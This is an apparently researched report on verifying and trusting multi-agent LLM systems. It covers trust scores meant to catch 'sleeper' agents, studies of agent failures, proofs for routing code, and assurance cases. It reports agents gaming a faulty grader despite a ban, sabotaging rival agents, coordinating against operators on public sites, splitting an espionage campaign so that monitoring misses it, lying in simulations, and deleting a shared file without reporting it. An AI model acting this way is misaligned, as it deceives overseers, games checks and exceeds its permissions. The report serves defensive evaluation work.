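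The method has a more basic limit with factual claims. A false statement that a batch of metal passed its strength test can be as clear, relevant and well written as a true one, and Llama's attention heads provide no independent information about the metal. The designers seem to accept this limit, since their system uses a search engine to check doubtful facts, but a search engine won't have the batch's test results either.

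### Trust scores that limit what an agent may do

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes breaking the link between trust and exposure by tying an agent's permissions to several scores. The method is designed to catch sleepers, agents that cooperate until others trust them and then misuse their access. A single score of agreeableness would miss sleepers because they stay agreeable.

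They give each agent five scores, for the reliability of its claims, its behavior, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability, and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score is a/(a + b), where a counts passed checks and b counts failed ones. Old checks gradually lose weight, and in their simulation a failure counts three times as much as a success. An agent that passes a fraction ρ of its checks therefore ends up with a score near

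ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ)).

That is 0.75 for an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks, and about 0.13 for one that passes 30 percent.

The scores then have to become one number. Suppose four of them are 0.75 and the score for reliable claims has fallen to 0.13. Their average is still 0.63, which would preserve a permission that requires 0.55. The weakest-link rule uses the lowest score instead, 0.13, and withdraws the permission. Nipu and colleagues use a softer version that stays close to the lowest score:

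Φ = (Σ αᵢ Tᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p = −6,

where the Tᵢ are the five scores and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, the example gives about 0.16. They also reduce the other four scores when the score for reliable claims is low, on the grounds that good manners are worth little in an agent whose claims are false.

The main theorem follows from this formula. If an agent's score for reliable claims is at most δ, then Φ is at most κδ, where κ depends on the smallest weight and is 1.31 when the weights are equal. The agent then loses every permission that requires Φ above κδ, however well it behaves in other respects.

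The mathematics is sound, but there is little evidence that the system would work, because Nipu and colleagues tested it only in a numerical simulation without any language models. One test confirmed the bounds on Φ in 20,000 random cases, which the proof already covered. In another, a sleeper's claims became unreliable after 80 steps, and the system withdrew the sleeper's permission an average of 3.1 steps later.

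That speed suggests that honest agents may lose their permissions too. With the simulation's settings, three steps lower the score for reliable claims only from about 0.75 to 0.68, which can reduce Φ by about a tenth at most. So the agent's Φ must have been barely above the 0.55 threshold while it was still honest. Two failed checks in a row would lower an honest agent's score just as far, and an agent that fails one check in ten has two failures in a row about once in a hundred checks. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lost their permissions. With equal weights, the theorem guarantees withdrawal of permissions only once the score for reliable claims is below 0.42, which would take a sleeper about 22 steps.

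The theorem also rests on three assumptions. The first two, that engineers know which scores depend on which others and that they choose a suitable threshold for each permission, seem manageable. The third is that every score comes from checks that are noisy but informative, so that an agent whose claims become unreliable starts to fail them. Such checks are easy to arrange for a purchasing agent's arithmetic. But if a supplier's claims about its metal were checked only against the certificate, Sapa's forgeries would have passed for 19 years and raised the score.

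## What working groups of agents have done

The experiments on trust put agents into games and simulations that measured one thing at a time. Groups of agents that answer research questions, write software or prove theorems leave long records of their messages and actions, and researchers have begun reading these to find out what goes wrong. Some groups have also done things their operators did not want or expect.

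### Records of failed tasks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems, whose gains on standard tests were often minimal. Experts read 150 of the records closely and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labeled the rest. The 14 kinds fall into three categories:

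- flaws in the system's design, such as agents that disobey the task or repeat steps
- misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification
- poor verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

The study's failure rates are out of date, because the agents ran on models like GPT-4 and Claude 3. Its list of 14 failure types is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that programmers had discussed on GitHub, and 63 percent of them matched none of the 14 types.

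Newer studies try to trace how a failure develops. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

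They then examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of these, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent mentioned it but continued without acting on it. One verifying agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so they got stuck again in a different way.

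These figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because all 95 runs had failed. A group that noticed the contradiction and corrected itself would often have succeeded, which would have kept it out of the sample.

Failures are also easy to blame on the wrong part of a system. In one public collection of 58 long runs, Wang and colleagues found 25 in which a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labeled the collection had blamed an agent for each of these 25 failures, most often the one that browsed the web, though that agent may have made mistakes too.

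The labels are uncertain. A language model labeled the 95 runs, and Wang and colleagues had no comparable human labels to check them against. In *MASIF* (2026), two people audited 45 records that an AI judge had already labeled. They found 21 more failures, but both of them spotted only five of these. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges can disagree about why a run failed even when they see the same output.

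### Successful groups make mistakes too

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed discussions with successful ones, which addressed part of the selection problem. The agents discussed questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields over several rounds. Of 500 discussions that ended with the right answer, 91.2 percent contained at least one error.

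| Error | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Successful and failed groups reasoned badly equally often, so the difference came from what they did afterward. Part of this is true by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover from its mistakes. The difference in coordination is harder to explain that way. Access to documents helped most, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. All the models had freely downloadable weights and were weaker than today's best.

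Those agents all worked for the same principal. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own principal, private files and private instructions. They recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as legal work, auctions and contract negotiations. They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent relied on quotations another agent had sent it and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four.

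In Chen's escape game, by contrast, most models paid to check their teammates' problems, but the rules listed checking as a possible move and gave its price. In the runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents checked claims about the world only when the procedure forced them to. The researchers relied partly on automatic labeling, which may have missed some checks, and they say their findings concern which failures occur, not how often.

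### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents could post on a public board, message each other and study a shared library. Every submission that passed the grader went into the library, and the first one accepted for a problem closed it to the other agents. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the checks.

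The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading software, and within 27 minutes the group had falsely "solved" the other 34. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, gives DeepMind's breakdown of how the agents behaved:

- 9 percent used the flaw despite their instructions.
- 5 percent hesitated at first and then used it too.
- 24 percent refused and raised the alarm.
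- 62 percent never noticed.

The cheating spread because the grader had approved every false proof in the library, so agents that went there to learn good technique learned the trick instead. Some saw that the cheating agents went unpunished and concluded that the ban would not be enforced. Vaid's coding agents behaved similarly, copying a cheating solution once it had passed. In both cases, a faulty check made bad work more credible than it would have been with no check.

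An operator could have noticed from the pace alone that something was wrong. The group took 57 minutes to finish the first 37 problems, then worked at nearly twice that speed to finish 34 that it had failed to solve in that time. The set included conjectures that mathematicians had not solved.

About a quarter of the agents tried to police each other, though nobody had asked them to. One audited the library, warned three others privately and announced that it would stop proving theorems until somebody restored order. Another confirmed in a test file that the trick worked, declined to use it, and posted a warning on the public board. Several sent the organizers suggestions for repairing the grader.

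None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalize a cheater. Each false proof permanently took a problem away from the honest agents, which persuaded some hesitant ones to cheat too.

DeepMind's researchers conclude that groups of agents need graduated penalties and open channels that people and other agents can audit. They are skeptical of relying on better graders, because agents can keep looking for new flaws. They have a point, since honest agents discovered the trick through the same library and board that spread it. But in this run a sound grader would have rejected all 34 false proofs, and the 24 agents who protested didn't get any of them removed.

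The percentages come from one run, although The Next Web reports that the behavior recurred in others. The 100 agents were copies of one model and reacted to each other, so they are not 100 independent observations. If an agent inclined to report the flaw had found it first, the split might have been very different. One protester also guessed that the problems were a test of its honesty, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

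### Reliable to whom?

According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI's agents turned public wiki sites into message boards, where they coordinated against their operator's intentions. An agent that passes on correct answers is reliable for the agents that receive them, but unreliable for an operator who wanted each agent to work alone. An operator therefore needs to measure the two separately, because smooth cooperation is evidence only that agents are reliable for each other.

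An agent's conduct can be poor even when the outcome passes every check. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues set up, a vendor's agent and a customer's agent had to settle a claim over poor service. Both filed the same settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed the cause of the fault, which its principal had told it to keep private, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

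Loyalty to a principal can also lead agents to sabotage each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. With each model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to retaliate. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

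Anthropic ran 120 such episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, although an agent had sometimes locked the others out first. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still going after four hours. In several of the Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would appear neutral but favor Rust, and the losers accepted the result and gave up the job their users had assigned them. This was better than sabotage, but the users had not agreed to the contest, and asking them would have been better still. Agents in some of the truces did ask for a human to step in.

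### Why agents find it hard to be peers

Anthropic found that agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They do worse when the partners they work with over time have their own goals and no fixed rank.

Searching for security flaws suits groups of agents, because one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 software projects, using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, since about half of its finds lay outside the areas the separate agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both may make sense.

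Building a computer game together was much harder, because each part depended on the others. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build one. The 80-agent groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most never became part of the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad. Assigning roles or appointing one agent chief executive made little difference.

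Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Agents from different companies would probably behave less uniformly, as Anthropic expects. But a manufacturer that runs fifty copies of one purchasing agent with the same instructions would have a setup close to the one in these experiments.

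More capable models do better on some of these tasks. Anthropic had an agent choose between routes using reports from four informants, one of which sometimes lied. As that informant lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. In the experiments that divided information among the agents, the groups that chose correctly about 85 percent of the time all ran on Mythos 5. Groups of other models chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time.

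### Lessons from incidents

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation draws lessons from the attack on Hugging Face and two other incidents. In one, Mythos 5 agents in separate British government tests coordinated through public code repositories. In the other, a hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces for other Claude agents. In this real example of the composition problem, Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign because no piece looked dangerous by itself.

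Anderson's second lesson is that many copies of a model can be dangerous even if the model has no lasting harmful goal. If something in a shared environment, such as a company's code base, leads one agent to misbehave, it may have the same effect on every copy that encounters it. Evidence that a model behaves well in most situations therefore does little to rule out a situation in which all the copies misbehave together.

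He also argues that rogue groups will tend toward ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal rarely needs help. The evidence is mixed, as he acknowledges. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to their own cybersecurity test and never moved on to a larger goal.

The last lesson is that training agents to correct one fault can produce the opposite one. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more willing to follow the group. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied to competitors, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated vending business. These behaviors disappeared when Anthropic left that training, and some business training, out of Opus 4.8.

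The Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to ordinary deployments, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests and used models with weakened refusals. There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report the attack, whereas about a quarter of DeepMind's agents protested. Anderson's possible explanation is that agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have consisted mainly of agents willing to take part.

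### How often such things happen

Nobody can work out a failure rate from a collection of failures. Even a reliable warning sign can mean very different things in different systems. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents agreed too early in 71 percent of failures and 20 percent of successes. If a fraction f of a system's discussions fail, and these percentages hold there too, then

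P(failure | early agreement) = 0.71f / (0.71f + 0.20(1 − f)).

Early agreement means a 78 percent chance of failure in a system that fails half the time, but about a 3.5 percent chance in one that fails 1 percent of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises developers to start from records of their own system, because the mix of failures in a published study reflects that study's tasks, tools and permissions.

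Many failures also leave no obvious trace. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines incidents in a working agent system that set off no alarm and caused no task to fail visibly. People discovered them hours to months later. Studies that begin with failed tasks would miss all of these incidents.

Companies don't publish everything they find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites when OpenAI had acknowledged only one. Much of that activity lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell whose agents had written the posts. There could therefore be many more incidents than the news has covered, though the typical incident is probably duller than those that were reported.

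Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of comparable runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. A manufacturer has these records for its own agents, but for its supplier's agents it has only records of its own orders and whatever the supplier chooses to disclose.

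## Ways to check a team of agents under one operator

A manufacturer can decide what each of its own agents sees, put checks between agents, and run the whole team on practice jobs before giving it real ones, as well as read the agents' records afterward.

Suppose the operator has three language-model agents: a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The operator asks for a small program that reads laboratory certificates and approves a batch of joints only if they break at a force between 40 and 50 kilonewtons. The planner divides the job into reading the figure, comparing it with the limits and recording the decision. But it tells the coder only to "approve joints that reach the required strength", so the coder writes a program that approves any joint that breaks at 40 kilonewtons or more. The program would approve a joint that breaks at 70 kilonewtons, which is too strong to let the rocket's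 nose cone come off.

### Self-checks, reviewers and tests

If the coder checks its own work, it will probably approve it, because the program does what the coder took the instruction to mean. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much such checks help, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, applies when a model keeps producing answers until a checker accepts one:

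gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If a coder is right 70 percent of the time and a checker accepts 95 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, about 85 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 15 percentage points. If the checker accepts 80 percent of wrong answers instead, the gain is only about 3.5 points.

Checking by a model from another family brought the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One reason self-checking brought small gains may be that newer models already check their work as they answer, which leaves little for a further check to find. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of its answers.

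A different model can catch more errors than the model that wrote the work, though the evidence doesn't settle why. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. When the model that wrote the work reviewed it twice in fresh sessions, it found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than the original one. Song also discarded one same-model run whose origin was doubtful and could not verify the records of the others, so somebody should repeat the comparison.

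The information given to the manufacturer's reviewer matters at least as much as the model it runs on. The planner's instruction omits the upper limit, so the reviewer needs the original request to catch the mistake.

An automated test doesn't rely on anyone's judgment to decide whether the code passes. For example, an engineer can give the coder's program a certificate for 70 kilonewtons and check that the program rejects it. The test is easy to repeat, but somebody has to think of it. If the coder writes its own tests, it may well try 39, 40 and 45 kilonewtons, and all three tests will pass.

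Tests also miss a lot that people care about. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written ones. Some changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem. The share may be lower now, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents couldn't respond to feedback. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict when they were written for one particular change but are used to judge any solution to the task.

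### Pass conditions for every subtask

In the example, the planner is the only agent that has read the whole request, which makes it a good candidate for writing the tests. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called VeriMAP on this idea:

1. The planner, GPT-4.1, divides the job into subtasks and names the inputs and outputs of each.
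2. It writes pass conditions for every subtask. Those that a program can check become short Python tests, and the rest become questions for a verifier agent.
3. A cheaper agent, GPT-4o mini, does the subtask without seeing the whole job.
4. If any condition fails, the agent gets the reason and tries again, up to three times in all.
5. If it still fails, the planner reads the record and writes a new plan, within a limit of five rounds.

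The manufacturer's planner could attach the conditions that the program must accept 45 and reject 39 and 70. The coder's program would then fail on 70, and the coder would learn about the upper limit from the error message.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a team that had no checks, a team whose verifier had only the subtask's instructions and context to go by, and GPT-4.1 working alone. These are the shares of problems each got right:

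| Problems | No checks | General verifier | VeriMAP | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Hard programs | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |
| Questions about news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |

VeriMAP came first every time, though it barely beat the single agent on Olympiad mathematics. One Olympiad problem was to find a value of x that never solves (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever a is. Both teams arrived at 2 and −2. For every a, the left side is 16 when x = 2, so 2 is correct, but it is 0 when x = −2, so −2 is wrong. The general verifier accepted −2, but one of VeriMAP's Python tests rejected it.

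The error rates are less favorable. On the hard programs, the general verifier wrongly passed 71.6 percent, the same share that its team got wrong. VeriMAP's conditions wrongly passed 23 percent and wrongly rejected 21.6 percent. In school mathematics, VeriMAP got 6.4 percent wrong and wrongly passed 6.4 percent, so apparently every wrong answer had met its conditions. In Olympiad mathematics, the figures were 58.8 and 55.4 percent. Retries partly explain this pattern, because the team keeps working until something passes, so the errors that remain are mostly those its checks can't detect.

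### Judgments that no test can settle

Often a decision can't be checked by running code, as when the planner must choose between two designs for the program or decide which problem the team should work on next. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this sort of judgment with pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident.

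The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very capable agents, did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each model's result has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, which is too large to rank the models. But the results show that skill at carrying out tasks doesn't guarantee skill at judging them, even on pairs that experts found clear. The labels are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposed research to find out which proposal was better.

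A weak model judge can still help if its only power is to reject work. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that when work must pass both a fixed test and a model judge, adding the judge can never let more bad work through, and the only error it can add is rejecting good work. An agent that persuades the judge gains nothing, because its work must still pass the test.

### Proving the program that routes the work

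An ordinary program decides where the planner's output goes, how often an agent may retry and which tools it may use. Nobody can prove what the planner will write, but engineers can verify this routing program in the same way as the payment gate, by assuming that the language models may return anything.

Take termination. Bhardwaj and colleagues let a failed check send work back to an earlier agent, whose allowance of attempts then starts afresh. If agent v may make mᵥ attempts per round and the team may go back R times, then

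total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵥ.

If the planner gets two attempts, the coder five and the reviewer three, and work can be returned twice, the manufacturer can calculate the limit before the run as (2 + 1) × (2 + 5 + 3) = 30 attempts. The returns need one shared counter because, if each agent had its own, two agents could send work back to each other forever, each restoring the other's allowance. The proof also assumes that every call to a model ends.

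Spending limits also require a shared view of the team's spending. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes one agent that can spend $45,000 and another that can spend $60,000. If both check a $100,000 budget before either has paid, both can spend their full amount and together exceed the budget. A program that tracks the whole budget and approves payments one at a time prevents this.

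*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks permissions by extracting a team's workflow from its code as a graph of steps. To check whether an agent could pay without human approval, it deletes every approval step from the graph and looks for a remaining path to the payment tool. It checks graphs of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further and proves, in Lean, limits on how information can flow through a program that calls language models, although the guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from whether the program finishes.

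Deadlock is easy to create by accident. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) gives an example in which a planner sends its plan to an executor and can also send it to a reviewer. If there is a review, a coordinator must read it before the executor's result. The run gets stuck if the result arrives first and the coordinator takes messages as they arrive. The paper's system generates each agent's program from one description of the whole workflow, and has the planner tell the coordinator whether to expect a review. Bollig and colleagues proved in Lean that programs generated this way never deadlock, even if a language model wrote the workflow during the run.

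| Property | What the proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | The run ends within 30 attempts | Whether the team achieved anything |
| Spending | The total stays below the ceiling | Whether the team bought the right things |
| Permissions | Every payment follows an approval | Whether the approver read the request |
| Deadlock | No agent waits forever for another's message | Whether the message is true |

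Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into the first of these gaps. The agent in one of their loops was returning empty output, so on every run the loop used up its attempts and stopped, as they had proved it would. They also proved only that runs end and that no job counts as done without a passing check, and relied on tests for the rest of their engine.

A proven limit on how many attempts a coding agent can make does not prevent a wrong program from being accepted. If a test passes 2 percent of wrong programs and the agent keeps submitting new wrong ones, the chance that at least one passes is about 10 percent after five attempts and 45 percent after thirty.

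### What checks cost and when to stop adding them

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of checking a coding agent on 500 programming tasks. The agent ran on MiniMax-M2.7, and the costs are relative to running it without checks.

| Check | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| The agent compares three options at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
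| The agent picks one of three finished attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| A small trained model calls for a comparison at 3.4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |

Selective checking solved about nine more tasks, which is not much more than the variation between runs, and the costs exclude running the small model. But a second coding agent gained nearly as much. Perfect selection among the three finished attempts would have solved 82.2 percent of the tasks, so the agent often had a correct solution available but failed to recognize it.

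Blocking bad actions leaves more tasks unfinished if the agent doesn't know what to do next. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service tasks to a planner, an actor and a verifier that all ran on the same small model. This team used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as a single agent. The verifier blocked actions in up to 94 percent of episodes, but after a block the team completed the task at most 21 percent of the time. In most settings, the team completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without breaking a rule. After three rejections, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so the verifier could only delay a violation.

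False alarms use up people's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. It should raise a problem only if

P(correct) × saving − cost of looking into it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose a warning has an even chance of being right, takes $20 of an engineer's time, and costs a further $30 in lost patience if it is wrong. It is worth $65 on average if a real bug would cost $200, and loses $30 if the "bug" is a $10 matter of style. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely by itself, and 46 percent of those comments led to a change in the code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

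Each further check also has fewer errors left to find. Suppose 8 percent of programs contain a bug that would cost $10,000, and each $50 review catches half of the remaining bugs. The first review saves $400 on average, the second $200, the third $100 and the fourth $50, so the fourth only breaks even. Additional reviews stop paying for themselves sooner when reviewers miss the same bugs, but this eventually happens even with distinct reviewers. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), returns were already diminishing with seven distinct checkers.

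According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), checking a hand-off is worthwhile if the step, with its check and a retry, fails less often than it would if the agent had spent the same tokens on the work itself. Aiming checks well can help more than adding extra ones. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), checkers that concentrated on the parts a repair was likely to affect raised the share of workable tasks from 70.4 to 87.4 percent, using nearly the same number of tokens as a single checker. A limit of about three rounds of criticism and revision seems sensible, since *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a system in which 96.5 percent of plans had settled by then, although a settled plan can still be wrong.

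### Testing the whole team

Even when a team of agents passes every check at every step, the team or the checks may still be faulty. One way to find out is fault injection, which means planting known faults and seeing what happens. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this to their own checks and found 47 that could pass anything. For example, a check that looks for faulty records passes if the agent has deleted the file, because it finds none. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 planted defects, but they missed 23.3 percent of the defects of a new kind that the researchers planted next. Engineers should therefore hold back some kinds of fault from testing until the checks are final.

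When testing a team, engineers should also insert faults into the messages between agents. They could remove the upper limit from the planner's instruction, change kilonewtons to pounds, delay the reviewer's reply, or have the coder report passing tests it never ran. They should then record which agent noticed and whether anything changed as a result.

An operator can check a team by replacing one member and testing the team again. When Xu and colleagues made o3 the planner instead of GPT-4.1, VeriMAP's score in Olympiad mathematics rose from 41.2 to 68.4 percent, but its score on the news questions fell from 78.2 to 55.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4 percent of the news questions correctly by itself, but a VeriMAP team with Sonnet as planner scored 64.6 percent. With either new planner, the general verifier also did better than VeriMAP's pass conditions on those questions. An operator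 that chose a planner by its solo score, or kept the old checks without testing them again, could have made the team worse.

A model update counts as a replacement too, even if the model's name stays the same, so the operator needs a stored set of jobs to rerun after every replacement. Detecting small changes takes many jobs: by the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 2,300 jobs per version.

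The operator can then release the team in stages. The new team first works on copies of real orders without acting on them, then handles a small share of orders, then more. Each stage has to be long enough to reveal rare mistakes. If the team makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 orders, a stage of 300 orders has only a 26 percent chance of revealing it. The number of agents also needs to grow from stage to stage, because larger groups can settle on different conventions from small ones.

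### Joining the evidence into one argument

An assurance case is a written argument that starts from a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The manufacturer might claim that its team pays for an unsuitable batch on at most one order in 10,000. It could divide the risk like this:

| What could go wrong | Evidence | Chance per order, at most |
|---|---|---|
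| An agent pays without going through the gate | Proof of the gate, and tests for other routes to the bank | 1 in 100,000 |
| The program misreads or misjudges a certificate | Tests, planted faults, monitoring | 2 in 100,000 |
| The laboratory result is false | Retests at a second laboratory | 5 in 100,000 |

By the union bound, the total is at most 8 in 100,000, so the claim holds if the figures are correct. The first figure is above zero despite the proof because the proof's assumptions could fail. The case should also state what would invalidate each piece of evidence, such as a new model or a new certificate layout, and the operator should monitor for those changes.

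In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues surveyed what fields such as power systems, robotics and communication networks require of AI agents. They ask for evidence that each agent is reliable and that communication, coordination and delegated authority between agents are sound. They also want tamper-evident logs, records of policy versions, a way for people to override the system, and clear responsibility for each part. They cite a safety standard, ISO 21448, under which developers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. For example, the manufacturer's team could send a person any certificate that isn't in kilonewtons.

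Al-Refai and colleagues found the same gaps in every field, including a lack of standard evaluations and little integration of formal verification with runtime monitoring. They hope for graded certification like aviation's, but for now operators largely have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

Judging by the manufacturer's figures, the laboratory is the next place to look, since it accounts for most of the risk. Halving the program's errors would lower the total only from 8 to 7 in 100,000. The laboratory's figure is also the hardest to support, because establishing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 60,000 retests without a false result.

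## Ways to check agents that belong to someone else

A manufacturer can log, test and replace its own agents, but it sees only the messages that an unfamiliar supplier's agent sends. It would like to know who sent them, what the sender is allowed to agree to, which model wrote them, whether they are true, and whether the supplier will keep its promises. A reputation or agents that could read each other's code would help, but a new supplier has no track record and will probably keep its software private.

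### How much agents differ

Agents differ too much in honesty for one level of checking to suit all strangers. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

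If these rates applied to orders and each order were independent, an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra would complete ten orders without cheating 92 percent of the time. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would do so about once in 20,000 attempts.

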